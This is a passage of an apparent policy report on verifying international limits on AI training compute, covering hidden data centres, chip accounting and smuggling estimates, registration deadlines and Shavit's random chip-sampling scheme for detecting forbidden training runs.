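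Underwater sites are the most thoroughly studied of the places where a data centre might be hidden. Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Existing underwater facilities are far smaller. The full-scale module that Microsoft ran off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 drew 240 kilowatts. Powering and cooling the chips look feasible, but repair is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, and technicians fix many such faults by hand.

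Satellites would probably not detect the heat from a running underwater cluster unless the water was shallow and calm. Underwater microphones might do slightly better, though analysts would struggle to identify the source. Monitors have the best chance of finding the cluster earlier, while the cheater is building the hulls and laying the cables. Building the hulls takes the same skills as building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay power cables. Monitors can follow the shipyards by satellite and the ships by their radio transponders. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would more likely choose a site underground or one disguised as ordinary industry, but that the risk at sea is not zero.

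The difficulty of repair is a weaker safeguard against small violations. At the rate of interruptions Meta experienced, and assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would stop about 550 times. A run of 10^24 FLOP would stop five or six times, and an operator with some spare equipment might finish it without sending anyone in to make repairs.

A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate of how much computing China could hide in total. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The group is 80% confident that, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents,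 before any allowance for detection. The estimate doesn't indicate how large any one site could be, but it suggests that a state with enough sites could hide far more than the 10,000 chips that satellites might notice in one place.

### What an undetected site could train

The next table shows how long clusters of H100s would take to reach the training limits in the proposals, under assumptions that favour the cheater (8-bit precision and 50% utilisation).

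| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |

A site with slightly fewer than 10,000 H100s, just too small for satellites to pick out reliably, could break most of the proposed bans within two weeks. It would take little more than a day to pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft and in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, and twelve days to pass Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit of 10^25. It would reach Bilge's lower limit of 10^23 in under three hours.

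Only the limits of 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan would hold against such a site. It would need more than three years to complete a run of that size, and the longest sensible run, by Rahman's estimate, is 740 days. Finishing in a sensible time would take between 16,000 and 85,000 H100s, depending on how fast AI was progressing. Satellites should find sites of that size if nobody disguises them, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that deliberate concealment would hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Even the most permissive limits therefore depend on cheaters being bad at hiding or on sources other than satellites.

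A run can reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP with far fewer chips than satellites can find. It would take 390 H100s to finish such a run within a month, a twenty-fifth of the number at which detection becomes reliable. Sixteen H100s could finish it in about two years and would draw less power than many supermarkets. With 1,000 chips, a size at which MIRI is unsure whether a search would succeed, a run would pass 10^24 FLOP in twelve days and 10^25 in about four months.

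Monitoring can detect clusters at some of the proposed size caps but not others. *A Narrow Path* bans clusters above about 10,000 H100s, which happens to match Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of the smallest cluster that satellites can find. However, it requires licences from 100 H100s, and a site that small looks no different from its neighbours. Aguirre's reporting threshold of 1,000 H100s falls between the two.

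When training takes 28 hours, the deadline for detecting a site has to fall before it is switched on. Construction gives inspectors more time. Epoch AI estimates that one building at a large American site took 20 months from foundation to operation, and satellite images can show land being cleared long before any chips arrive. An agreement could therefore measure the time allowed for detection from the start of construction. This would help most with large, purpose-built sites, because a few hundred chips can go into an existing building, where there may be no construction to see.

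### Why the goal should be in megawatts

Satellites and electricity meters detect heat and power, so the smallest data centre they can find is better stated in megawatts than in chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 10,000 H100-equivalents is the number of H100s that 10 megawatts can run. With newer chips, which do more computing per watt, the same 10 megawatts would provide more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

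Epoch AI projects that the computing run on each megawatt will rise quickly at the same American site. With three buildings, the site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents (measured by 8-bit speed) and uses 237 megawatts for its computers, or roughly 8,400 H100-equivalents for every 10 megawatts. Two more buildings, due in 2028, would raise the total to 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts, so 10 megawatts in the new buildings would run about 45,000 H100-equivalents.

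A site with 10 megawatts of such chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six hours and 10^27 in less than nine months, which is short enough to make cheating worthwhile under an agreement that had slowed AI progress. A site of that size could then exceed even the highest proposed limits. An agreement that restricted chip production might keep the newest chips scarce, but only if it took effect before they spread. Otherwise, a detection goal that stayed at 10,000 H100-equivalents would require inspectors to find smaller and smaller buildings.

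Baker and colleagues think two other methods could still work if a developer divided its computing among relatively small clusters. Whistleblowers can report a site of any size, and a chain of custody, which records who holds each chip from the factory onwards, doesn't depend on what a building looks like. But the custody records would have to be good enough to catch smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, and a hidden site of 10,000 would need at most about 3% of that total.

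## How many chips may go unaccounted for

Inspectors who can't find a small hidden site from outside can start at the factory instead and ask where every chip went. The calculation is a stocktake:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips located − chips proved destroyed

Nuclear inspectors do a similar sum for plutonium and uranium and call the result "material unaccounted for". With chips, a remainder may come from chips in a secret data centre, but also from chips in a warehouse, chips scrapped without paperwork, or counting errors, so it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. The parties to an agreement would have to decide how large a remainder to accept.

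Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is a small example of chips going unaccounted for. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, though the two figures show only that they weren't at the sites Nvidia checked.

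### New chips and old ones

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have monitors follow each new AI chip from the factory through testing, packaging and assembly until someone installs it at a declared site. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. For every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Each government would update the register at least every 90 days.

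Under the same draft, a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Otherwise a government could write off chips as scrap and then repair them. The commentary suggests that governments buy up broken chips for this reason.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking of new chips to work, because a secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today and governments could halt production as a last resort. Stealing enough chips in transit gets easier when a violation requires fewer of them, but they find no cluster size at which tracking would fail. China's growing chip industry complicates tracking, since inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

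Chips sold before the agreement are harder to account for because nobody tracked them from the factory. Nvidia often sells chips to a server assembler, which sells them to a cloud company, which may resell them. Scher and colleagues would reconstruct these histories from several years of sales records and check them through interviews and inspections. They would also pay owners to bring chips into monitored sites and use police stings against the black market. New firmware could make old chips report their locations, but an owner could decline to install it.

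These methods work best when the government wants to find the chips. A rival wouldn't be reassured by voluntary declarations, because it would assume some chips had stayed hidden. Scher and colleagues are somewhat reassured that even classified programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

### What the public figures show

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to tally roughly who owns 20.2 million chips. Large companies named in the data own 15.7 million, Chinese customers own 1.12 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners hold 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million outside the named large companies, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. This last figure is a judgment, as they give no calculation for it.

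The unit is described as chips, but the figures fit H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, and Chinese companies' holdings at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Both shares are consistent with a world total of 20.2 million.

The same number of H100-equivalents can represent very different numbers of physical chips. In Epoch AI's sales data, it takes nearly seven H20s, a model that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, to equal one H100 at 8-bit precision. One of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips equals about two and a half H100s. A million missing H100-equivalents could be 400,000 Blackwells or almost 7 million H20s. Inspectors would count physical chips, so a treaty would need an agreed way to convert those counts into H100-equivalents.

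Here, "traced" means only that Epoch AI has attributed the chips to an owner. It estimates Nvidia's total sales, mostly from revenue, and divides them among buyers using company statements and analysts' estimates, such as a 21% share of data-centre revenue for Microsoft. It has no records of individual chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the data show who owns chips, not who uses them or where they are. A treaty inspectorate would still have to locate the 15.7 million chips with known owners, although it could start by asking owners such as Microsoft for inventories.

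Most of the chips without a named owner probably belong to ordinary businesses. Epoch AI's category for these chips includes dozens of small cloud companies and state-backed projects in countries such as France and Canada, as well as Tesla, which reported owning 120,000 H100-equivalents.

A remainder of a million is also too small for these data to measure reliably, because an error of 5% in the total would create or erase it. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its failure to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from the "Other" category, which had inflated that category and the world total by around a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its estimates have a 90% interval spanning a factor of two. It covers only the largest chip designers and doesn't subtract retired chips. A register of serial numbers would avoid many of these errors, but only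 for registered chips.

Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page updated in November 2026, reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock of 20.2 million at the end of 2025 would grow to roughly 50 million by the end of 2026. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter alone.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Estimates of smuggling are a separate indication of how many chips leave the official record. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. Epoch AI used two methods. The first added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of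 black-market vendors in China by the volume each one handles, which gave a median of 700,000.

To adjust for undiscovered cases, Epoch AI assumes a detection probability with a median of 25% and a 90% range from 10% to 80%, influenced by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody knows the true rate for chips, and the estimate depends heavily on it. The true total is 1.25 times the known amount if investigators have found 80% of diversion, and ten times if they have found 10%.

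Other estimates are just as uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median estimate of 140,000 (CNAS 2025). C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records and found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, enough to buy about 540 H100s at $25,000 each. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and the gap between 540 and 660,000 suggests that searches of trade records may reveal only a small share of smuggling.

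Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so the Chinese government could find many of them and register them. The United States would then have to judge whether China had declared them all, using an American estimate of the total that might be too high or too low by a factor of two.

### Share and absolute number

Losing track of 1% of the world's chips would leave about 202,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, out of 20.2 million. Few stocktakes are much more accurate than that. Gathered into one cluster and run at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, the missing chips would perform about 2 × 10^20 operations per second. They would reach 10^26 FLOP in about six days, and the 10^24 limit in the Scher draft in under an hour and a half.

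Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They are answering critics who see little point in tracking down old chips because new production will soon outnumber them. If a million H100-equivalents went missing in 2025 and were never found, they would make up 5% of that year's stock and only 2% of a later stock of 50 million, but they could still train the same model. Hidden chips wear out, but typically over several years, and a forbidden training run may take days.

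The argument for absolute numbers is convincing for a training limit, because when an agreement stops everyone else from training, a cheater needs only enough chips to finish the forbidden run. A share of the world's chips would be the better measure if the main danger were one country gaining more computing power than its rivals, since a cheater with 1% of the chips could hardly win an open race against the other 99%.

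The share of chips that may go unaccounted for determines how accurate the accounts need to be. If a treaty tolerates 20,000 unaccounted-for chips, for example, the permitted error falls from one chip in 1,000 to one in 2,500 as the stock grows from 20 million to 50 million. The Scher draft would let its governing council cap annual chip production. The cap is mainly meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips before it withdraws, but it would also keep the accounting from getting harder every year.

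### Who might hold the missing chips

The six-day calculation assumes that one party controls every missing chip, that all the chips work, and that they sit in one cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat their figure of one million chips as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The real danger is likely to be smaller.

Some missing chips no longer work. Inspectors arriving years later would want proof that these chips were destroyed, but their owners had no reason to keep it. Epoch AI counts about 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia and Google chips for 2022 and 2023. If owners had scrapped a quarter of that capacity without keeping records, inspectors would count 400,000 H100-equivalents as missing. In its estimates, Epoch AI assumes that the cloud company CoreWeave retired about half of its 17,000 oldest chips during 2023.

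Other chips are sold in small lots. Reporters who investigated the Chinese black market in 2024 found more than 70 distributors, many selling dozens of chips a month. According to Epoch AI's summary, one vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A company with 300 H100s could still reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days, but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26.

Two large cases, Megaspeed and an alleged diversion of servers made by the American company Supermicro, however, account for almost 90% of the computing in Epoch AI's list of known diversion. Even these chips may have gone to many buyers, but a channel that can move tens of thousands of chips could also supply a single state programme.

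Scattering offers less protection when one owner holds all the chips. Rahman's simulations showed that an owner can train a model across many small sites, though less efficiently. A government with 4,000 chips spread across a thousand rooms might therefore threaten a training limit, even though a thousand hobbyists with four chips each do not.

### What the proposals would accept

The Scher draft's 120-day deadline for finding clusters above 16 H100-equivalents also applies to the first register. The draft exempts smaller sets, but governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales in case someone assembles a new cluster from loose chips. According to the commentary, the aim is to bring in all clusters above the limit and the "vast majority" of AI chips, and the drafters don't expect many loose chips to remain. The commentary doesn't specify how many chips could be missing before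 the agreement had failed.

An appendix to the draft allows much more than 120 days for the smallest clusters. The next table compares the appendix's deadlines with the time a cluster would need to reach the draft's training limit at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 2.8 hours |
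| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 days |
| 1 | Never | 32 years |

Scher and colleagues put large clusters first because these can reach the training limits soonest and are the easiest to find. For clusters of 10,000 chips down to 16, each deadline falls at or just before when a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden training run.

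The registration deadline can come too late for clusters between the listed sizes. A cluster of 9,000 chips has until day 10 to register but could reach the limit in 31 hours. Governments are supposed to start tracking clusters above 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect. Doing this well would reduce the gap. The operative text and the appendix also need to be reconciled, because a government can't register every cluster within 120 days and also take two years to register the smallest.

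Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists no tolerable number or share of missing chips for any of the other proposals. This includes the proposals by Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, which it lists as having both production tracking and a register of chip locations. Koopmanschap and Barten's own test of success is that all new and existing chips above the threshold enter monitored sites. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't specify what an inspector should do when the count is 500 chips short.

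### Working backwards to a tolerance

The parties could derive a tolerance from two figures, the training limit and the response time. Response time here means the time from the start of a secret run until other governments have discovered and stopped it. The largest tolerable stock in one party's hands is the number of chips that would just reach the limit in that time:

tolerable chips = training limit ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × response time in seconds)

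This calculation converts a training limit to a cluster size as before, but uses the response time instead of how long a cheater would be willing to wait. The table assumes H100s at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation.

| Response time | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,700 | 17,000 | 170,000 | 1.7 million |
| 30 days | 390 | 3,900 | 39,000 | 390,000 |
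| 90 days | 130 | 1,300 | 13,000 | 130,000 |
| 1 year | 32 | 320 | 3,200 | 32,000 |

With a response time of 30 days, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow about 2% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to be missing. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow 0.002%, or one chip in about 52,000. Two of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, each holding 72 Blackwell chips, would use up nearly all of that allowance. Public estimates of the chip stock are much less accurate than the 0.002% limit would require.

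The response time is likely to be long. If governments update the register every 90 days, a discrepancy could go unnoticed for almost that long, and they would then need to investigate it, find the site and decide what to do. Halving the response time doubles the tolerance, so faster inspections can partly make up for poor records. The exemption for sets of 16 H100s fits the same formula with a response time of two years.

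The figures in the table apply to chips that one party could use together. To set a worldwide tolerance for missing chips, negotiators could divide these figures by the largest share of the missing chips that one party might hold, and then by the share that still work. Suppose that no party holds more than 10% of the missing chips and that 80% work. With a response time of 90 days, the tolerance would rise from 130,000 chips to about 1.6 million under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, and from 130 to about 1,600 under a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten's million chips would then be acceptable under the highest proposed limits but far too many under the lowest.

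The 10% is invented for illustration, and no public data support a particular value. It would also be wrong for chips a government had hidden on purpose, because one party would control all of them. Negotiators who can't rule out deliberate hiding should use the table without this adjustment. They might also want to stop a run well before it reached the limit, which would lower the tolerance further.

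The tolerance has to apply to total losses since the agreement began, because small losses add up. If 0.1% of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had disappeared, the loss would have been 2,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in six days. A loss that size might look like a clerical error in one quarter's accounts, but after five such quarters somebody could have 10,000 H100-equivalents.

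## Sampling known chips to a stated probability

A chip that inspectors have located can still take part in a forbidden training run. Inspectors could hardly examine all of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, but they could check a random sample, as nuclear inspectors do with the items on a state's inventory. Shavit (2023) calculated how large the sample would have to be in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* His goal is a 90% chance of catching any run above a chosen size within 30 days of its end.

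### What a sampled chip would reveal

A frontier model is too large for one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds a slice of the model's weights. Shavit would have the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pause the chip at random moments and copy the slice to storage. The firmware would also compute a hash of the slice, a short fingerprint that no other data could realistically match, and store the hash where the owner can't alter it. The timing must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights just beforehand.

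Inspectors could learn little from a slice of weights alone. The owner would therefore keep a transcript of every training run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. For each hash on a sampled chip, the owner would have to provide the transcript of the run that produced the hashed weights. Inspectors would rerun a few segments to check that the transcript was genuine, then calculate from it how much computing the run had used. They would do this on a neutral cluster with no outside connection, so that they never saw the owner's data or code.

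At each inspection, the inspector would confirm the chip's serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. Chips could send their hashes to a central server without a visit, but Shavit assumes that a government with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security. He argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that a later inspection would reveal. A cheater would therefore have to falsify the records of every chip in the run and hope that inspectors picked none of them. Refusing to hand over a chip would suggest guilt, as refusing a request does in a financial audit.

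### Building the formula

Suppose an owner has C chips, each performing a operations per day, and uses some of them for T days to perform H operations. This takes at least H ÷ (a × T) chips, so the probability that a chip drawn at random took part is at least H ÷ (a × T × C).

A chip that took part gives the run away only if it saved a snapshot. Chips save f snapshots a day on average, at random moments, so the chance that a chip saves none in Tm days is e^(−f × Tm). Multiplying the chance that the chip took part by the chance that it saved at least one snapshot gives q, the probability that a single drawn chip reveals the run:

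q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

Inspectors draw s chips in each monitoring period of Tm days. All of them miss with probability (1 − q)^s. A run of T days spans T ÷ Tm periods, so the chance that inspectors miss it every time is (1 − q)^(s × T ÷ Tm). To reach a detection probability of p, they need this to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − q), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives Shavit's formula:

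s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

(The end of Shavit's appendix omits the reversal and tells inspectors to sample "no more than" s chips. The main text has it right.)

One row of his table covers a projected model with 280 billion parameters, trained by the recipe DeepMind used for its Chinchilla model. The owner has 100,000 H100s.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this row |
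|---|---|---|
| H | Size of the run | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| a | Operations per chip per day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| C | Chips the owner has | 100,000 |
| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Monitoring period | 30 days |
| p | Detection probability | 0.9 |
| s | Chips to inspect per monitoring period | about 63 |

The run would take one H100 about 115,000 days, or 314 H100s a year. A chip drawn at random from the 100,000 has a 0.314% chance of being one of those 314. Each chip in the run saves three snapshots in 30 days on average and has a 95% chance of saving at least one. The chance q that a drawn chip is in the run and has saved a snapshot is therefore about 0.298%. For a 90% chance of drawing at least one such chip, inspectors need log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.00298) = 771 inspections over the year, or about 63 in each monitoring period.

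The table's caption gives the length of the run as 30 days, but the printed figure of 771 is correct only for a year-long run. The error hardly matters, because a 30-day run would still require about 760 inspections a year. The shorter run needs twelve times as many chips, so inspectors are twelve times as likely to draw one of them.

A cheater gains little by slowing down or speeding up a run. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to 100 times its length lowers the detection probability by less than 5%, because inspectors get more rounds of sampling. A faster run doesn't help either, because it uses more chips for less time. The expected number of snapshots depends on the total chip-days, which stay the same.

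However, the deadline does not ensure that inspectors catch a fast run before the model exists, because the 30 days begin when the run ends. Shavit suggests that inspectors who want to intervene earlier could aim for a fraction of the real limit and sample continuously.

They could also shorten the monitoring period. With a seven-day period and the same rate of snapshots, only half of the chips in a week-long run would have saved one, so the yearly number of inspections would nearly double. Saving snapshots about four times as often would bring that number back down, but the extra interruptions could waste a lot of computing time, because the other chips in a run may have to wait while one is paused.

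### From one owner to the whole world

Several owners could each lend a few chips to a shared run, and a government could order them to. Suppose 100 companies with 100,000 H100s each contributed about three chips to the run in the example. An inspectorate that checked 771 chips a year at one of these companies would have about a 2% chance of noticing the run. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling the whole stock. With 10 million H100s in the world, catching the run takes about 77,000 inspections a year.

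Shavit estimated the staff required by assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, to allow for several more years of production. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would then take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. He expected one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners sent them to a central location. At that rate, the world would need about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

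Shavit's imagined stock equals 30 million H100-equivalents. The real one, about 20 million at the end of 2025, probably passed that size around the middle of 2026. The number of inspections depends on the combined speed of all the chips, so it is the same for 20 million H100s as for 8 million chips that are each two and a half times as fast. (With a mixture of chips, inspectors would have to draw the faster ones more often.)

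The next table applies the formula to 20 million H100-equivalents and keeps Shavit's other settings. He assumes that chips run at their full 16-bit speed, which is the same speed as in the cautious assumption used earlier, 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Inspections a year for 20% detection | For 50% | For 90% | For 99% | Inspectors needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
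| 10^27 | 150 | 460 | 1,500 | 3,100 | 2 |
| 10^26 | 1,500 | 4,600 | 15,300 | 30,600 | 15 |
| 10^25 | 14,800 | 46,000 | 153,000 | 306,000 | 153 |
| 10^24 | 148,000 | 460,000 | 1.53 million | 3.06 million | 1,530 |

The work rises in proportion as the limit falls because a smaller run occupies a smaller share of the world's chips. Twenty million H100s working all year could complete about 6,300 runs of 10^26 FLOP or 630,000 runs of 10^24. Each of the smaller runs leaves a hundredth as many traces, so inspectors have to draw a hundred times as many chips to be equally likely to find one. When q is very small, log(1 − q) almost equals −q, and for a detection probability of 90% the formula reduces to a rule of thumb:

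inspections a year ≈ 2.4 × (operations all the chips could perform in a year ÷ size of the run)

If the stock grew to 50 million H100-equivalents, roughly the projection for the end of 2026, the same rule would require 3.8 million inspections a year for a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

A couple of inspectors could therefore handle the sampling for the 10^27 limits in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan. For the 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft and in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, inspectors would have to examine one chip in 13 each year. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector, this would take more than five times as many inspectors as the IAEA has.

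His rate may be too pessimistic. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposes random inspections to enforce American export controls, in which owners would mail the selected chips to a local government office. It estimates that each inspection would take less than ten minutes of staff time and cost about $200, apart from fixed costs. At those rates, 1.5 million inspections a year would require about 160 full-time staff and cost $300 million, which governments could afford. But the inspectors in that plan would only check a chip's identity and look for tampering. They wouldn't read training logs, let alone verify a transcript.

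Sampling on this scale would also disrupt data centres. CNAS estimates that about 5% of Nvidia's A100 chips fail each year under heavy use, so a programme that removed one chip in 2,000 would add little to ordinary repairs. Removing one chip in 13 would take out more chips than ordinary failures do, though inspectors could reduce the disruption by visiting the large sites.

### Runs just above the limit

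Shavit guarantees a 90% chance of detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, H. Only snapshots taken after the first H operations are evidence of a violation, because the owner could lawfully have stopped at that point. A run that barely exceeds H leaves very few such snapshots, so the formula's figures apply once the run has performed another H operations. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, 1.5 million inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

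Shavit thinks that failing to detect a smaller excess may matter little, because a model's error falls slowly as training compute grows. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, doubling the compute helps about as much as seven or eight months of improvement in methods. An inspectorate could also set the legal limit at half the amount it wants to prevent.

A reporting level would remove most of the problem without changing the limit. The Scher draft requires monitoring of every run above 10^22 FLOP, so an undeclared run becomes a violation once it passes 1% of the limit. Nearly every snapshot from an undeclared run of 10^24 FLOP would then be evidence of a violation, and the same 1.5 million inspections would have about a 90% chance of catching the run.

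### Chips that inspectors never draw

The formula assumes that every chip can be sampled. A chip missing from the register can't be, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimates suggest that hundreds of thousands could be missing. Shavit also leaves out consumer graphics chips and warns that many older data-centre chips lack the necessary security features. He accepts that these unmonitored sources set a lower bound on the size of training run his system can detect.

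Shavit would also exempt some registered chips. Scientists use the same hardware for climate models and other work, and he knew of no simple way to tell whether a chip had been training an AI system. Until researchers find one, he would let owners keep a fraction of their chips free of the logging firmware, and governments would press them to opt in more chips over time. Exempting even 1% of the stock would leave out enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which a stated detection probability of 90% would not cover.

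### Tampering and false alarms

Inspectors also have to recognise tampering when they see it. If a cheater tampered with every chip in the run and inspectors recognised the tampering only half the time, q would halve, and they would need twice as many inspections to keep the same detection probability. Shavit's formula leaves out this factor, which amounts to assuming that inspectors always recognise tampering.

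He also sets no acceptable rate of false alarms. He requires the transcript test to accept genuine transcripts with high probability but does not say how high. Inspectors can hardly avoid this choice, because tiny variations in the hardware prevent a training segment from giving exactly the same result twice. They have to decide how large a difference to allow.

If inspections wrongly flagged 1% of compliant chips, the IAEA's typical false-alarm rate, inspectors would have to investigate about 150 false alarms a year when looking for runs of 10^26 FLOP and about 15,000 when looking for runs of 10^24 FLOP. A low limit therefore requires a much more reliable test as well as more inspectors. To keep false alarms to one a year at 10^24 FLOP, the test could wrongly flag at most one in 1.5 million compliant chips.

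### The origin of the 90%

Shavit calls 0.9 the inspectors' "desired probability" and doesn't derive it. The IAEA's "high" detection probability is also 90%, but he doesn't cite it as the source. He assumes that cheaters will break the rules only if they can still appear compliant. The chance of exposure needed to deter them depends on how much they stand to gain and lose, which Shavit doesn't estimate.

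CNAS also chose 90% without deriving it. Its formula for the number of inspections, ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S), is nearly the same as Shavit's, where p is the desired confidence and N is the number of chips missing from a stock of S. It leaves out the snapshots because inspectors can tell a chip is missing when the owner can't produce it. Detecting with 90% confidence that 10,000 chips, representing a large training cluster, are missing from a million takes 229 inspections. To reach that confidence within any six-month period, inspectors would need about 460 a year.

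*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a proposal for private auditors from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), states its detection goal in words rather than numbers. It calls for enough inspections to detect diversion "with high probability within a reasonable timeframe".

Lowering the required probability from 90% to 50% would cut the number of inspections by 70%, while raising it to 99% would double the number. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, going from 90% to 99% would take another 15,000 inspections a year, or perhaps fifteen more inspectors. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it would take another 1.5 million inspections a year. Negotiators might therefore accept a lower probability for small runs than for large ones.

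### Logging and sealing the chips

Nobody has yet built the logging system that Shavit described. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, places it among methods that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The H100 already provides some foundations, since it checks its firmware's signature at startup and can report on its own state. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that logging on individual chips was one to five years away. They thought it worth attempting on existing chips but expected it to be more useful on chips with strong security.

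New hardware would take longer to spread. Ansari cites an estimate for a related idea, chips that count their own operations, which would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years before enough of them are in use. If a treaty were signed in 2027, enough hardware of this kind might not be in use until the early or mid-2030s.

Ansari supports Shavit's reliance on later inspection, arguing that treaty hardware needs to reveal tampering but doesn't have to be impossible to break. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests tamper-evident enclosures when someone can inspect the chips and misuse doesn't need to be prevented immediately. Waiting for an inspection suits a limit of 10^24 FLOP poorly, because 10,000 H100s can exceed that limit in days.

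*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger design, which seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that controls everything entering and leaving the chip. The second processor could block forbidden work as well as record it. If the design worked, inspectors would sample chips mainly to check that the seals were intact.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a way to tell whether a chip is busy with a large task without trusting the manufacturer's firmware. The method relies on how quickly the chip solves timed cryptographic puzzles and how its memory behaves. The paper leaves a statistical theory of detection to future work, so an inspectorate couldn't yet use the method with Shavit's formula.

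### Checking the transcripts

Shavit left open the problem of how to check transcripts. Researchers had already devised "proof of learning", in which a developer proves ownership of a model by showing how it was trained, but others had found ways to forge the evidence. A treaty needs a stronger version, because a cheater knows the run's true history and may be willing to use more computing on a forgery than on the run itself.

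Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, gave a first, partial way to check whether a training transcript is true. They found that a language model becomes temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If the transcript is true, this effect should appear in the copy of the model saved right after each portion of the data. They tested the idea on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on other models with up to a billion. Their new checks required about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself, plus whatever inspectors use to rerun segments.

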